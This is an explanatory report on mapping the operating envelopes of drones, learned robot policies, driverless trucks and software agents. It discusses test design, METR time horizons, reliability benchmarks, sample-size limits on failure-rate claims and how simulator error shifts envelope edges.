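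The same drone therefore has a different envelope for every set of specifications. In their follow-up, Page and colleagues allowed a heading error of 5.5 degrees but a deviation of only 0.875 m from the path, so its envelopes are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The right values depend on the job, since straying 4 m from the path may be harmless over open sea but dangerous beside the leg of a rig.

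### Finding the part that sets the limit

A flight has to satisfy all three specifications, so the operating envelope is the overlap of three separate envelopes. In each wind direction, the part with the lowest limit determines where the edge lies. On one of the four missions, three different parts set the limit within a 60-degree range of wind directions:

| Wind at the edge | Part that set the limit | Behaviour in the simulation |
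|---|---|---|
| 7 knots from 30° | Actuators | The sideways control used up its reserve 60 to 70 seconds into the flight |
| 6 knots from 10° | Guidance | The drone repeatedly strayed too far from its path |
| 8 knots from 330° | Controller | Heading, forward speed and sideways speed were too far from their targets |

To raise this drone's wind limit of about 7 knots, an engineer needs to know which part failed. If, in some wind direction, the actuators can cope with 7 knots, the controller with 9 and the guidance with 12, better guidance software will not enlarge the envelope. More powerful actuators would raise the limit to 9 knots, where the controller would become the limiting part.

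Knowing what sets the limit also helps an operator who cannot change the drone. If the actuators set it, the operator can decide whether a smaller reserve is acceptable on a day with few gusts. If the guidance sets it, the operator can ask whether the drone needs to stay so close to its path.

The scores show where a problem appears, which may not be where it started. The route planner has no score, so if it chooses a path with sharp turns across the wind, the resulting problem will appear in the score for the actuators or the controller. The numbers in knots are also provisional, because the team had not yet flown the real helicopter around a rig and had assumed a steady wind, without the gusts that real structures create. The simplified flight model is a further source of error.

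### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Many newer robots have no separate guidance and control systems to score. Instead, they use a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images directly into movements, usually after training on recorded demonstrations. Researchers mostly test these policies by changing one condition at a time and counting successes.

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested two policies on a real robot arm that picks up objects from a table. Both had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations, and each succeeded in about 65 per cent of 30 trials under normal conditions. The team then ran at least 20 trials of each policy under each of twelve changes: three colours of light, three colours of tabletop, four distracting objects, a person standing nearby and a different table height.

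Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the robot's success rate from about 65 to about 10 per cent, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. Someone watching the robot would probably have expected the person to matter more. The demonstrations had included objects all over the table, but always at one height, and changing the height shifts where objects appear in the overhead camera's image.

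They also tried to predict these results without running the robot. An image generator edited ordinary camera pictures to show each change, such as blue light or a laptop on the table. The method measured how far each edited picture was from familiar ones in the policy's internal representation. It set the threshold for "unfamiliar" so that about 35 per cent of ordinary pictures exceeded it, to match the normal failure rate. If 90 of 100 edited pictures are unfamiliar, the predicted success rate is 10 per cent.

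The predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Errors of that size are hard to distinguish from chance with only about 20 real trials per change. The method is most useful for ranking conditions, so testers know where to look first. It cannot detect a change that leaves the pictures the same, such as a heavier object.

The team used the ranking to choose three conditions for extra training and collected about 100 demonstrations in each. Success in those conditions rose by a factor of two to seven. It also rose by a factor of two to five in lighting and tabletop colours for which they had collected no new demonstrations. However, the test results from before the retraining do not describe the retrained policy's performance.

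### Camera, light and layout in simulation

Simulation allows many more trials. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven kinds of condition in a standard set of simulated tasks and tested ten policies that take written instructions. The table gives success rates for three of them. The second is a version of the first without a wrist camera.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 |
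|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| External camera | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting position | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% |

All three policies look nearly perfect under the original conditions, but moving the external camera or changing the arm's starting position causes large drops in performance. How the changes rank depends partly on the ranges the team chose. They moved the camera up to twice as far away and by as much as 75 degrees around the scene, and there is no lighting change of equivalent size. The averages also don't show the camera angle at which a policy begins to fail. The benchmark divides its tasks into five difficulty levels, but these reflect how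 often four policies succeeded, so they don't show that angle either.

The wrist camera explains much of the tolerance to light. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external camera's image, three policies still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of tasks. When they blacked out both cameras' images, almost every task failed.

*RoboLab* (2026), another simulated benchmark, found success rates of 90 to 100 per cent under changes in shadows, colour temperature and brightness, including a 500-fold change in light intensity. It also moved the wrist camera as well as the external one, and estimated which displacements were typical of successful runs. Successful runs clustered tightly around the wrist camera's normal position, but the robot could still succeed with larger displacements of the external camera. A wrist camera thus protects a robot against changes elsewhere in the room, but the robot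 might fail if the camera's bracket is bent.

A policy can also tolerate a change because it ignores the input that changed. Rewording the instructions did comparatively little harm to OpenVLA-OFT, and on one group of tasks the model did about as well with no instruction. When Fei and colleagues asked policies to pick up a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm often reached for the original object. An envelope measured by varying only the wording would therefore look wide, but it would be close to empty if the requested object were varied too.

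Testing one change at a time leaves out the corners of the scenario space. If two changes had independent effects, the success rate with both would be

s₁ × s₂ / s₀

where s₁ and s₂ are the success rates with each change alone and s₀ is the rate with neither. For OpenVLA-OFT, combining the table's figures for lighting and image noise gives 85.8 × 76.7 / 97.1, or 67.8 per cent. In a separate experiment with 2,000 repeated trials, the team found that pairs of changes consistently did more damage than this formula predicts. An operator who finds the limit for each condition separately and then allows all combinations within those limits will draw the envelope too large.

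More recent policies score much higher. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8 per cent on LIBERO-Plus for its policy of the same name, compared with 69.6 per cent for the best existing policy in the 2025 study. With changed starting positions, the new policy succeeded in 96.2 per cent of tasks, while no policy in the 2025 comparison had reached 50 per cent. Changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult.

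### What real robots add

Dimming the light in simulation darkens the camera image, but on a real robot it may not. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) ran four learned policies on a low-cost arm and then cut the room light to about one eleventh. The cameras compensated automatically, so this large change in a scenario parameter made the policies' input images barely darker. A map with room brightness on its axis would therefore apply only to robots with similar cameras, and it would help to record image brightness as well.

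Real trials can also show which step of a task fails, as the drone's three scores do. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026), robots picked up a part and inserted it into a socket. When the lighting changed, a policy trained from scratch on colour images picked up the part about as often as before, but its successful insertions fell from 4 in 10 trials to 1 in 16. For a version that started from a network trained on ordinary photographs, they fell from 9 in 10 to 8 in 13. Policies that used three-dimensional measurements of the scene did not get worse. These results suggest giving the robot better information for the insertion, since the pickup already works.

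The samples are small, however. If lighting had no effect, a difference as large as the one for the first policy would occur about 5 per cent of the time, and one as large as the second about 18 per cent. The researchers also often stopped testing a configuration after two or three trials if it was clearly failing, so there is least evidence about the conditions in which the robots did worst.

Few studies run enough trials per condition to establish a low failure rate. The table shows the lowest risk limit that each study could support with 95 per cent confidence if every trial succeeded. *GenPA* (2026) tested a robot moving a connector between two hubs in normal conditions, with clutter, and with only a phone's light. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) ran 1,506 of the LIBERO-Plus tasks once each.

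| Study | Trials per policy in one condition | Lowest limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* | 1 | 95% |
| *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* | 10 | 26% |
| Majumdar and colleagues | 20 or slightly more | 14% |
| *GenPA* | 50 | 5.8% |

The study with one run per task can still estimate the average effect of moving a camera, because it pools hundreds of tasks, but it cannot show that the robot is reliable at any single task. At a risk limit of 5 per cent, the robot arm with a 65 per cent success rate has an empty envelope even in normal conditions, so more trials would not help. These studies mostly measure how much performance drops when conditions change, which is useful for improving a robot, but an operator can't determine from it where the robot is safe to use.

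### Driverless trucks and staged widening

Companies that already run vehicles on public roads often start with a small declared domain and enlarge it in steps. Aurora, a US developer of self-driving trucks, is a well-documented example:

| Date | Addition to the driverless domain |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Dallas to Houston, by day |
| July 2025 | The same route at night |
| October 2025 | Fort Worth to El Paso, including dust storms |
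| February 2026 | Rain, fog and heavy wind, and routes to Phoenix and Laredo |
| July 2026 | A new truck and new hardware, starting on Dallas to Houston |

Aurora began its commercial driverless trucking service in Texas after completing its safety case (Awan, 2025, *Aurora begins commercial driverless trucking in Texas*). By the company's account, it scheduled trips at that stage for clear weather, and its trucks slow down if they meet unexpected rain, snow or fog. It added night driving after three months. By then, according to Aurora (2025), three trucks had driven 20,000 miles without a driver. Changing only the time of day on a familiar route makes it easier to find the cause if something goes wrong.

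Before launching its El Paso route, Aurora had to validate its trucks' behaviour in the dust storms that occur there, according to its *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025). Trucking Dive explained that in a dust storm the truck slows down and, if necessary, pulls over or leaves the highway. Dust storms can therefore lie inside the envelope for avoiding harm but outside the envelope for delivering freight on time.

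Aurora (2026) reported that bad weather had constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40 per cent of the time in 2025. Before extending these operations to rain, fog and heavy wind, the company ran more than four million tests. In its announcement, it did not break the tests down by condition or explain what counted as a pass, so outsiders cannot use the total to determine the limits of the envelope, such as how many millimetres of rain an hour the system can handle.

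According to the same announcement, the trucks had driven 250,000 miles without a driver by January 2026, with no collisions that the company attributed to its system. If the risk per mile were constant, this would support a rate of at most one such collision per 83,000 miles, with 95 per cent confidence. The trucks drove most of those miles before they were cleared for bad weather, so the miles are poor evidence about rain. Until the trucks have driven enough miles in rain without a driver, that evidence has to come from simulation, closed tracks and trips with a safety driver.

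In 2026 Aurora changed its truck and prepared a safety case for the new vehicle and hardware. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Aurora started the new truck on the Dallas to Houston route before the rest of the network. This is consistent with treating a changed machine as a new system.

The new trucks are also built to run without the observer who rode in the earlier ones. Aurora says the observers did not drive and only monitored the trip and helped with breakdowns. In July, FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* reported an analyst's view that the truck makers PACCAR and Volvo had not fully approved operation without an observer. The permitted conditions can therefore depend on the vehicle's maker as well as the developer of the driving system.

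Waymo takes a similar approach to weather. Its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes extending the company's methods for rain, fog and sandstorms to snow. A domain can also shrink, as Waymo's did in November 2026, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways.

Aurora planned to have more than 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of 2026. By early December it had built just over 20, and production was due to rise to 20 a week, according to *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investment site. Late parts and quality checks had slowed assembly, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026), which reported on the company's October call with investors. Aurora will be slow to collect driverless miles in rare conditions until more trucks are on the road.

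## How is the envelope of a software agent mapped?

Tasks given to a software agent in words have no natural scale, unlike wind speed. A tester who has flown a drone in winds of 8 and 10 metres per second can reasonably expect a similar result at 9. But nobody can say how far cancelling a meeting is from finding out why some customers have paid twice, or which tasks lie between them.

Testers have to construct the axes of a software agent's envelope before they can map it. They can order tasks by how long people take to do them, keep the tasks fixed and vary the conditions, or rate each task on several kinds of difficulty.

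### Task length as a scale

The best-known scale is how long a task takes people. METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR found that the time experts need strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. It suggests that agents struggle to string many actions together more often than they lack the skill for a single step.

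METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

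ln( s / (1 − s) ) = b × log₂( h / t )

Here s is the probability of success on a task that takes people time t, and h is the task length at which success is 50 per cent, called the 50 per cent time horizon. The slope b sets how quickly success falls with each doubling of task length. The curve is a surrogate model with one scenario parameter, task length. For a risk limit of 20 per cent, the envelope ends at the 80 per cent horizon.

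With a slope of 0.6, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours has the following horizons at higher success rates:

| Success required | ln( s / (1 − s) ) | Times task length must halve | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 2 hours |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.3 | 24 minutes |
| 95% | 2.94 | 4.9 | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 4.60 | 7.7 | 36 seconds |

The 80 per cent horizon is about a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon is about a two-hundredth of it. Real results give similar ratios. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. These figures imply a slope of 0.56 and a 99 per cent horizon of about half a minute.

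METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons. Estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the results would be very sensitive to broken tasks. If 2 per cent of tasks have a faulty checker that rejects correct answers, even a perfect agent can score at most 98 per cent. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent, an agent would have to complete 299 different tasks of similar length without a failure, but one recent analysis of METR's data had only 228 tasks of all lengths. An operator who needs 99 per cent reliability therefore can't use this curve to find the edge of the envelope.

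A time horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone, because agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. METR doesn't add up the lengths of tasks that could be divided among people, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks.

### How precise are the horizons?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its 50 per cent horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there were too few failures to show where its ability ended. If the slope is 0.6, that interval corresponds to a 99 per cent horizon between 1.5 and 20 minutes.

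In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and warned that its existing tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives that model's 80 per cent horizon as four hours.

METR updated its evaluations in November. The update adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

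Longer tasks help only if testers know how long they take people. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. The time scale is therefore least certain for the longest tasks, where the strongest models begin to fail.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human times. METR's average leaves out people who failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a two-hour horizon could really be 52 minutes or 4.6 hours. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent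 in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, but an operator needs the horizon itself to decide which tasks to give an agent.

Task length also doesn't predict difficulty equally well at all lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

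This matters when an envelope's edge falls in the flat part of the scale, as GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes does. If an agent succeeds at about 80 per cent of tasks throughout that range, a small change in its measured success rate could move the edge from 25 minutes to 5.

### Tasks of the same length

An agent with a 50 per cent success rate at a given task length can succeed reliably at some tasks of that length and fail reliably at others. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length decided most of the outcomes. Length is an incomplete description of the conditions, as rain is for robot B if darkness is left out, and the curve averages over the missing conditions.

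METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in ways that METR described and Witkin later listed in *Against the METR graph*. An agent in the tests doesn't have to deal with other people or agents, seldom has to save a scarce resource, and rarely faces serious consequences for a mistake. Witkin also criticises the human completion times because they came from a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they succeeded substantially less often when people judged the whole result than when an automatic check scored it.

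Data from inside AI companies show how much the choice of tasks matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through these two figures has a slope of 0.46 in log-odds per doubling of task length, which puts the 50 per cent horizon at about 2.2 hours and the 80 per cent horizon at about 16 minutes.

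Naam also estimates 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. Extrapolations from METR's results for current models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that the charts badly misrepresent real work.

Part of the gap probably comes from whose time the testers measure. METR times people who are new to a project, while Naam notes that an expert in the field may be as much as ten times faster. That would leave a factor of three or four to be explained by messier work. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so its measurements could be right despite a gap of this size. The gap does show that an operator can't use a horizon from METR's tasks as the envelope for a different kind of work.

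Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more general objection to scales like this, arguing that AI capability has no scale like temperature, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Without such a scale, claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down depend on which scale is chosen. An envelope only requires that longer tasks really are harder. If they are, stretching the scale changes the envelope's size but not which tasks are inside it. The scale's spacing still affects the shape of the fitted curve, and therefore any prediction for task lengths with few tests.

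### Varying the conditions around a task

A tester can keep the tasks fixed and make the conditions harder, rather than putting the tasks in order. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) did this with 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. One task is to book a passenger on the cheapest flight from London to Paris. The agent can use any method, and a program then checks whether the passenger has a confirmed seat on the right flight.

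Gupta reworded the instructions at two levels. Light rewording used synonyms, different date formats or a different order of requirements. Medium rewording added irrelevant information, corrections partway through and paraphrases. The tools worked normally in half of the runs. In the other half, about 17.5 per cent of tool calls went wrong, for example by timing out, exceeding a request limit or returning incomplete data. Gupta ran every combination twice and defined a "reliability surface", which gives the probability that k runs all succeed (pass^k) at each level of rewording and tool faults. The edge of the envelope is where this surface falls below the required success rate.

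A tool-fault rate of 10 per cent is twice a rate of 5 per cent, but a rewording score of 0.2 isn't necessarily twice as far from the original as a score of 0.1, because the score is a sum of weights that Gupta gave to different kinds of change.

Of the study's 1,280 runs, 480 used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 480 used OpenAI's GPT-4o, both from 2024. Another 320 tested different kinds of fault separately. Gemini succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9 per cent) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.1 per cent) with medium rewording.

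The 160 runs at each level of rewording cover only 20 tasks, with eight runs per task, so they can't be treated as independent. If they were independent, a drop of 14 successes would be too large to blame on chance. As it is, the agent failing every run of two tasks could account for all 14 extra failures. An operator could deal with two such tasks more easily than with a slight loss of reliability on every task.

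Some of the study's other claims do not fit its tables:

| Claim | Results in the tables |
|---|---|
| Success in one run overstates reliability by 20 to 40 per cent | In the areas with the largest gap, travel and shopping, 87.5 per cent of single runs succeeded and 75 per cent of tasks succeeded twice, an overstatement of 17 per cent |
| Tool faults reduce success more steeply than rewording | The drops given for faults, 7.5 and 10 points for two agent designs, are the same as those for rewording; in the separate fault tests, agents facing a mixture of faults still succeeded in 96.25 per cent of runs |
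| A simple agent is more robust than one that reflects on its mistakes | With medium rewording, the simple agent succeeded in 72 of 80 runs and the other in 69 |

The simple design, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and using tools. The other, Reflexion, adds a step in which the model reviews a failure before trying again. ReAct also recovered from 38 of 47 tool faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. All these differences favour ReAct, but they are small enough to have arisen by chance. The success rates for separate areas are also doubtful, because Gupta describes five tasks in each area and no whole number of successes in the resulting 10 or 30 runs gives 87.5 per cent.

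Even without these problems, the study would support only a rough envelope. ReAct failed in 8 of its 80 runs with medium rewording. If those runs were independent, the lowest risk limit they could support with 95 per cent confidence would be about 17 per cent.

More runs would have cost little. The 480 runs with Gemini cost 12 cents, so running all 20 tasks 299 times under each of the six combinations of rewording and faults would have cost about $9 for one agent design. Those runs would have shown which of the 20 tasks the agent could do reliably under each combination. Predicting success at other tasks would have required a larger set, and someone has to write each new task and a way to check its result. METR, whose tasks can take much longer, needs at least one to two weeks for about 1,000 runs, partly because the testing software breaks and people have to check suspicious results.

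### The software around the model

ReAct and Reflexion used the same models, so comparing them tests the surrounding software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. The scaffold provides tools and additional features such as memory. Other writers use "harness" for both.

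This software can change the envelope considerably even when the model stays the same. In Gupta's study, a travel task took 5.4 tool calls on average. Suppose that 17.5 per cent of calls fail, independently of one another, and that one call left unanswered ruins the task. The harness could simply repeat a failed call:

| Attempts allowed per call | Calls that never succeed | Travel tasks with every call answered |
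|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 35% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 85% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 97% |

Two extra attempts raise the share of tasks that the faults don't ruin from about a third to nearly all. The same rule wouldn't help if a service had changed the format of its data, since every attempt would return the new format. It could also do harm if the original request had gone through and only the reply was lost, because Bob might then have two seats.

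The tester holds the system fixed, including its rule for repeating a call, the instructions that come with every task, the memory, the tools, and the budget of time and text. The rate at which the tools fail is part of the environment. METR first tries out harnesses on a separate group of tasks and later checks whether the model had enough budget, so its results describe an agent set up with some care. An operator who halves the budget is running a different system, which may have a smaller envelope.

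In *Terminal Agents*, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) survey agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They found that results depend jointly on the model, the harness and the computer environment. In one system, shortening the text that commands return reduced how much of the budget the agent used and made it more accurate. Keeping files from one step to the next lets an agent build on earlier work, but it can carry earlier mistakes forward. The results of comparing whole systems depended on the benchmark, and Bin and colleagues could not always tell which component caused a difference.

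A statement such as "this model can do two-hour tasks" is therefore incomplete without a description of the software around the model. Bin and colleagues recommend reporting that software and the conditions in which it runs. It would also help to record any point where the software waits for a person's approval, since human help can change an agent's envelope as it does a robot's.

### Rating tasks on several demands

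Two tasks that each take people an hour can be hard for different reasons. One may require obscure knowledge, while the other needs a long plan in which each step depends on the one before. A tester can rate each task on several such demands and fit a model that predicts the agent's success from all the ratings together. Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have worked on general ability scales of this kind for AI.

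Suppose that raters score planning (P) and tool use (T) from 0 to 5, and that the tests of an invented agent give

ln( s / (1 − s) ) = 6 − P − T / 2

With a risk limit of 5 per cent, the left side must be at least 2.94, so the envelope contains every task for which P + T/2 is at most 3.06.

| Task | Planning | Tool use | Predicted success | Inside the envelope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder a product from a supplier | 1 | 3 | 97.1% | Yes |
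| Find a new time for a meeting of six people | 2 | 2 | 95.3% | Yes |
| Plan a week of deliveries for three vans | 4 | 1 | 81.8% | No |

This method lets an operator rate a new task and read the prediction off the map before the agent has tried it, which is impossible with only a list of successes and failures.

The ratings have to be consistent, however. If one rater gives the meeting task 2 for planning and another gives it 3, its predicted success drops from 95.3 to 88.1 per cent, and it moves outside the envelope. Raters also need to rate tasks without knowing how the agent did. Otherwise they may rate a task as difficult because the agent failed it, and the ratings would then appear to predict failures that the raters already knew about.

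The choice of formula also affects the envelope. In this one, an easy part of a task makes up for a hard part, so the agent is predicted to pass a task with the highest rating for tool use as long as the task needs no planning. That may be wrong, because an agent that cannot operate a booking system will fail to book a flight however simple the plan is. In such cases, it makes more sense to fit a separate curve to each demand and multiply the probabilities. An agent that is 97 per cent reliable on each of two demands is then predicted to succeed at about 94 per cent of tasks that need both, which puts those tasks outside an envelope that allows 5 per cent failure. The two formulas can give similar predictions for most of the tested tasks but different predictions for tasks that combine demands in a new way.

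*AgentOmnia* (2026), a framework from a team at Huawei Cloud, labels each task with a field of use, one or more of ten capabilities it requires, such as planning or keeping track of changes, and one or more of eight sources of difficulty. The labels record whether a task needs planning but not how much. Testers can therefore use them to find which kinds of task an agent handles badly, but not the amount of planning at which it begins to fail.

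OmniaBench contains 1,431 tasks, which is large for a test of agents, but this is only about four tasks for each of its 354 narrow fields. If an agent completes all four tasks in a field, the upper limit on its failure rate there is still 53 per cent. Grouping the tasks into 90 broader fields gives about 16 in each, and completing all 16 lowers the limit to 17 per cent. Results for separate fields can therefore point to weaknesses, but most are too uncertain to serve as an envelope unless the tester assumes that performance in one field is related to performance in others.

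### Uneven ability

Connecting results in this way is risky because AI models have uneven, or "jagged", abilities. Reid and colleagues describe models as highly capable in some areas and much less so in others, in a pattern unlike people's. An employee who can write a legal contract can almost certainly fill in a form, but a tester cannot assume the same of a model. A model's success at a difficult task is therefore weaker evidence that it can do easier ones than a person's success would be.

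OpenAI found large differences even within its own research work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35 per cent of those that involved launching it, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Launching seems to have something in common with both monitoring and code-writing, but averaging their rates gives 52 per cent, which is 17 points too high for launching. There is no good reason to expect the halfway figure, because nobody has shown that launching lies between the other two on any scale that affects the agent's success.

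A Gaussian process has the same difficulty, because it relies on distances between conditions. For a drone in the wind, physics gives some reason to expect gradual changes over most of the range. For tasks described in words, the tester has to choose a measure of distance, such as the similarity of two descriptions. In Gupta's tests, medium rewording turned some successes into failures, although the requested result stayed the same. Two descriptions can be close on almost any measure and still have different outcomes, in which case the Gaussian process's narrow uncertainty range would be misleading.

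A tester can check whether interpolation works by hiding some results and trying to predict them from the rest. If 20 tasks involve monitoring training runs and the tester hides the results of two at random, the results of the other 18 will probably predict them well, but this shows only that similar tasks have similar results. Hiding all 20 and predicting them from other kinds of work is a much better test of whether the map applies to new kinds of task. If those predictions fail, the tester should treat each kind of task as a separate condition and claim nothing about untested kinds.

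The unevenness follows some patterns. Reid and colleagues explain that developers improve agents by training them on tasks whose results a program can check. So agents do best in software engineering, where errors show up quickly, and struggle more in areas such as law, where a qualified person has to judge the work. Whether a program can check the result is therefore a sensible parameter to add to a map of an agent's envelope.

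Testers have seldom varied this parameter, because automatic checks make large numbers of runs practical. METR's original tasks and all of Gupta's can be checked automatically, so these tests mostly cover work that agents can be expected to do well. METR's November update began to cover tasks without automatic checks. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

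Ordinary office work can also be harder than benchmark scores suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of capabilities. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees.

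For tasks that only people can judge, mapping mainly takes up the judges' time. To support a risk limit of 5 per cent for one kind of task, they have to assess 59 different results and find no failures. If each assessment takes an hour, this is about a week and a half of full-time work. A new model or harness would require new tests. An operator may do better to map only the few kinds of task that the agent will receive, using examples from past work, and to keep a person in charge of everything else.

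## What happens to the map when the model is wrong?

Testers rarely map an envelope from real runs alone. They fill in most of it with a model, such as a flight simulator for a drone or simulated customers for a software agent. Any difference between what the model predicts and what the real system does, called modelling error, can put the edge of the envelope in the wrong place.

### How far an error moves the edge

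Suppose that a drone's margin falls as the wind rises and reaches zero at w*, the true edge. Near the edge, the margin in a wind of w knots is about g × (w* − w), where g is how much the margin falls per knot. A simulator that overstates the margin by e puts the edge where g × (w* − w) + e equals zero. The edge therefore moves outwards by about

e / g

When a simulator overestimates the margin by 0.1, the error in the mapped limit depends on how steeply the margin falls as the wind increases. With a true limit of 12 knots, the map would show 14 knots if the margin falls by 0.05 per knot, but 22 knots if it falls by only 0.01 per knot. The same simulator can therefore be good enough for headwinds, if the margin falls steeply there, and useless for tailwinds, if it falls gently.

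The formula assumes that the margin changes linearly and the error stays constant, which is more doubtful across a range of 10 knots than across 2. It is also of little use for a performance boundary. If a drone loses control when its motors reach full power, the margin drops so steeply that a small error in the margin hardly matters. But a simulator whose motors are too strong might put the drop at 18 knots instead of 15.

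A simulator can also misplace the edge by understating how much the margin varies, even if it predicts the average margin correctly. In the earlier example of a drone landing on a pad, the margin had a standard deviation of 0.4 m, and the envelope for a 1 per cent risk limit ended at about 8 m/s. A simulator with too little turbulence might give a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The average margin needed would drop from 0.93 to 0.70 m, and the edge would move to 9 m/s. In real winds of that speed, the drone would miss the pad in 4 per cent of landings.

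### Unsafe conditions inside, safe ones outside

An optimistic error in the model puts unsafe conditions inside the envelope, while a pessimistic error leaves safe ones out. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call the results "false confidence" and "false alarms", respectively. A false alarm takes up engineers' time and may keep a drone on the ground when it could have flown. False confidence can lead to the loss of the drone or an injury to someone below it.

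False alarms are also easier to discover. Suppose a simulator predicts failure in 50 of 1,000 conditions, and the tester repeats those 50 on a real track. If 20 of them are safe, the tester can correct the map. But the tester hasn't checked the other 950 conditions on the track, and if the simulator is wrong about 2 per cent of them, 19 unsafe conditions remain inside the envelope. To find them, the tester has to do real runs in conditions where the simulator predicts success. The best conditions to test are usually just inside the predicted edge of the envelope, where even a small simulator error can change the prediction from failure to success.

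### Two models of one helicopter

Page and colleagues compared two ways of simulating the small helicopter in their oil-rig missions, to see whether the faster one was good enough. Their non-linear model calculates the forces on the rotors and fuselage in detail. In a linear model, doubling the control input simply doubles the response. This approximation holds only near the flight condition for which engineers derived the model. The team therefore derived linear models on a grid of 13 forward speeds, 9 wind speeds and 12 wind directions, and blended neighbouring models as the helicopter moved between conditions, a method called stitching.

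The team flew the same mission with both kinds of model in 2,880 wind conditions and left the guidance and control software unchanged.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A brief control movement while hovering | Close |
| A mission in a 1-knot wind | Close, with a small timing difference that builds up over about two minutes |
| A mission in a 10-knot wind, near the edge | Close for speeds and attitude (heading and tilt), poor for control inputs |
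| Envelopes below 10 knots | Fair |
| Envelopes above 10 knots, in tail and cross winds | Poor |

The faster models were therefore adequate mainly in winds where the helicopter could clearly fly, and they became unreliable at about the wind speed where the edge of the operating envelope began.

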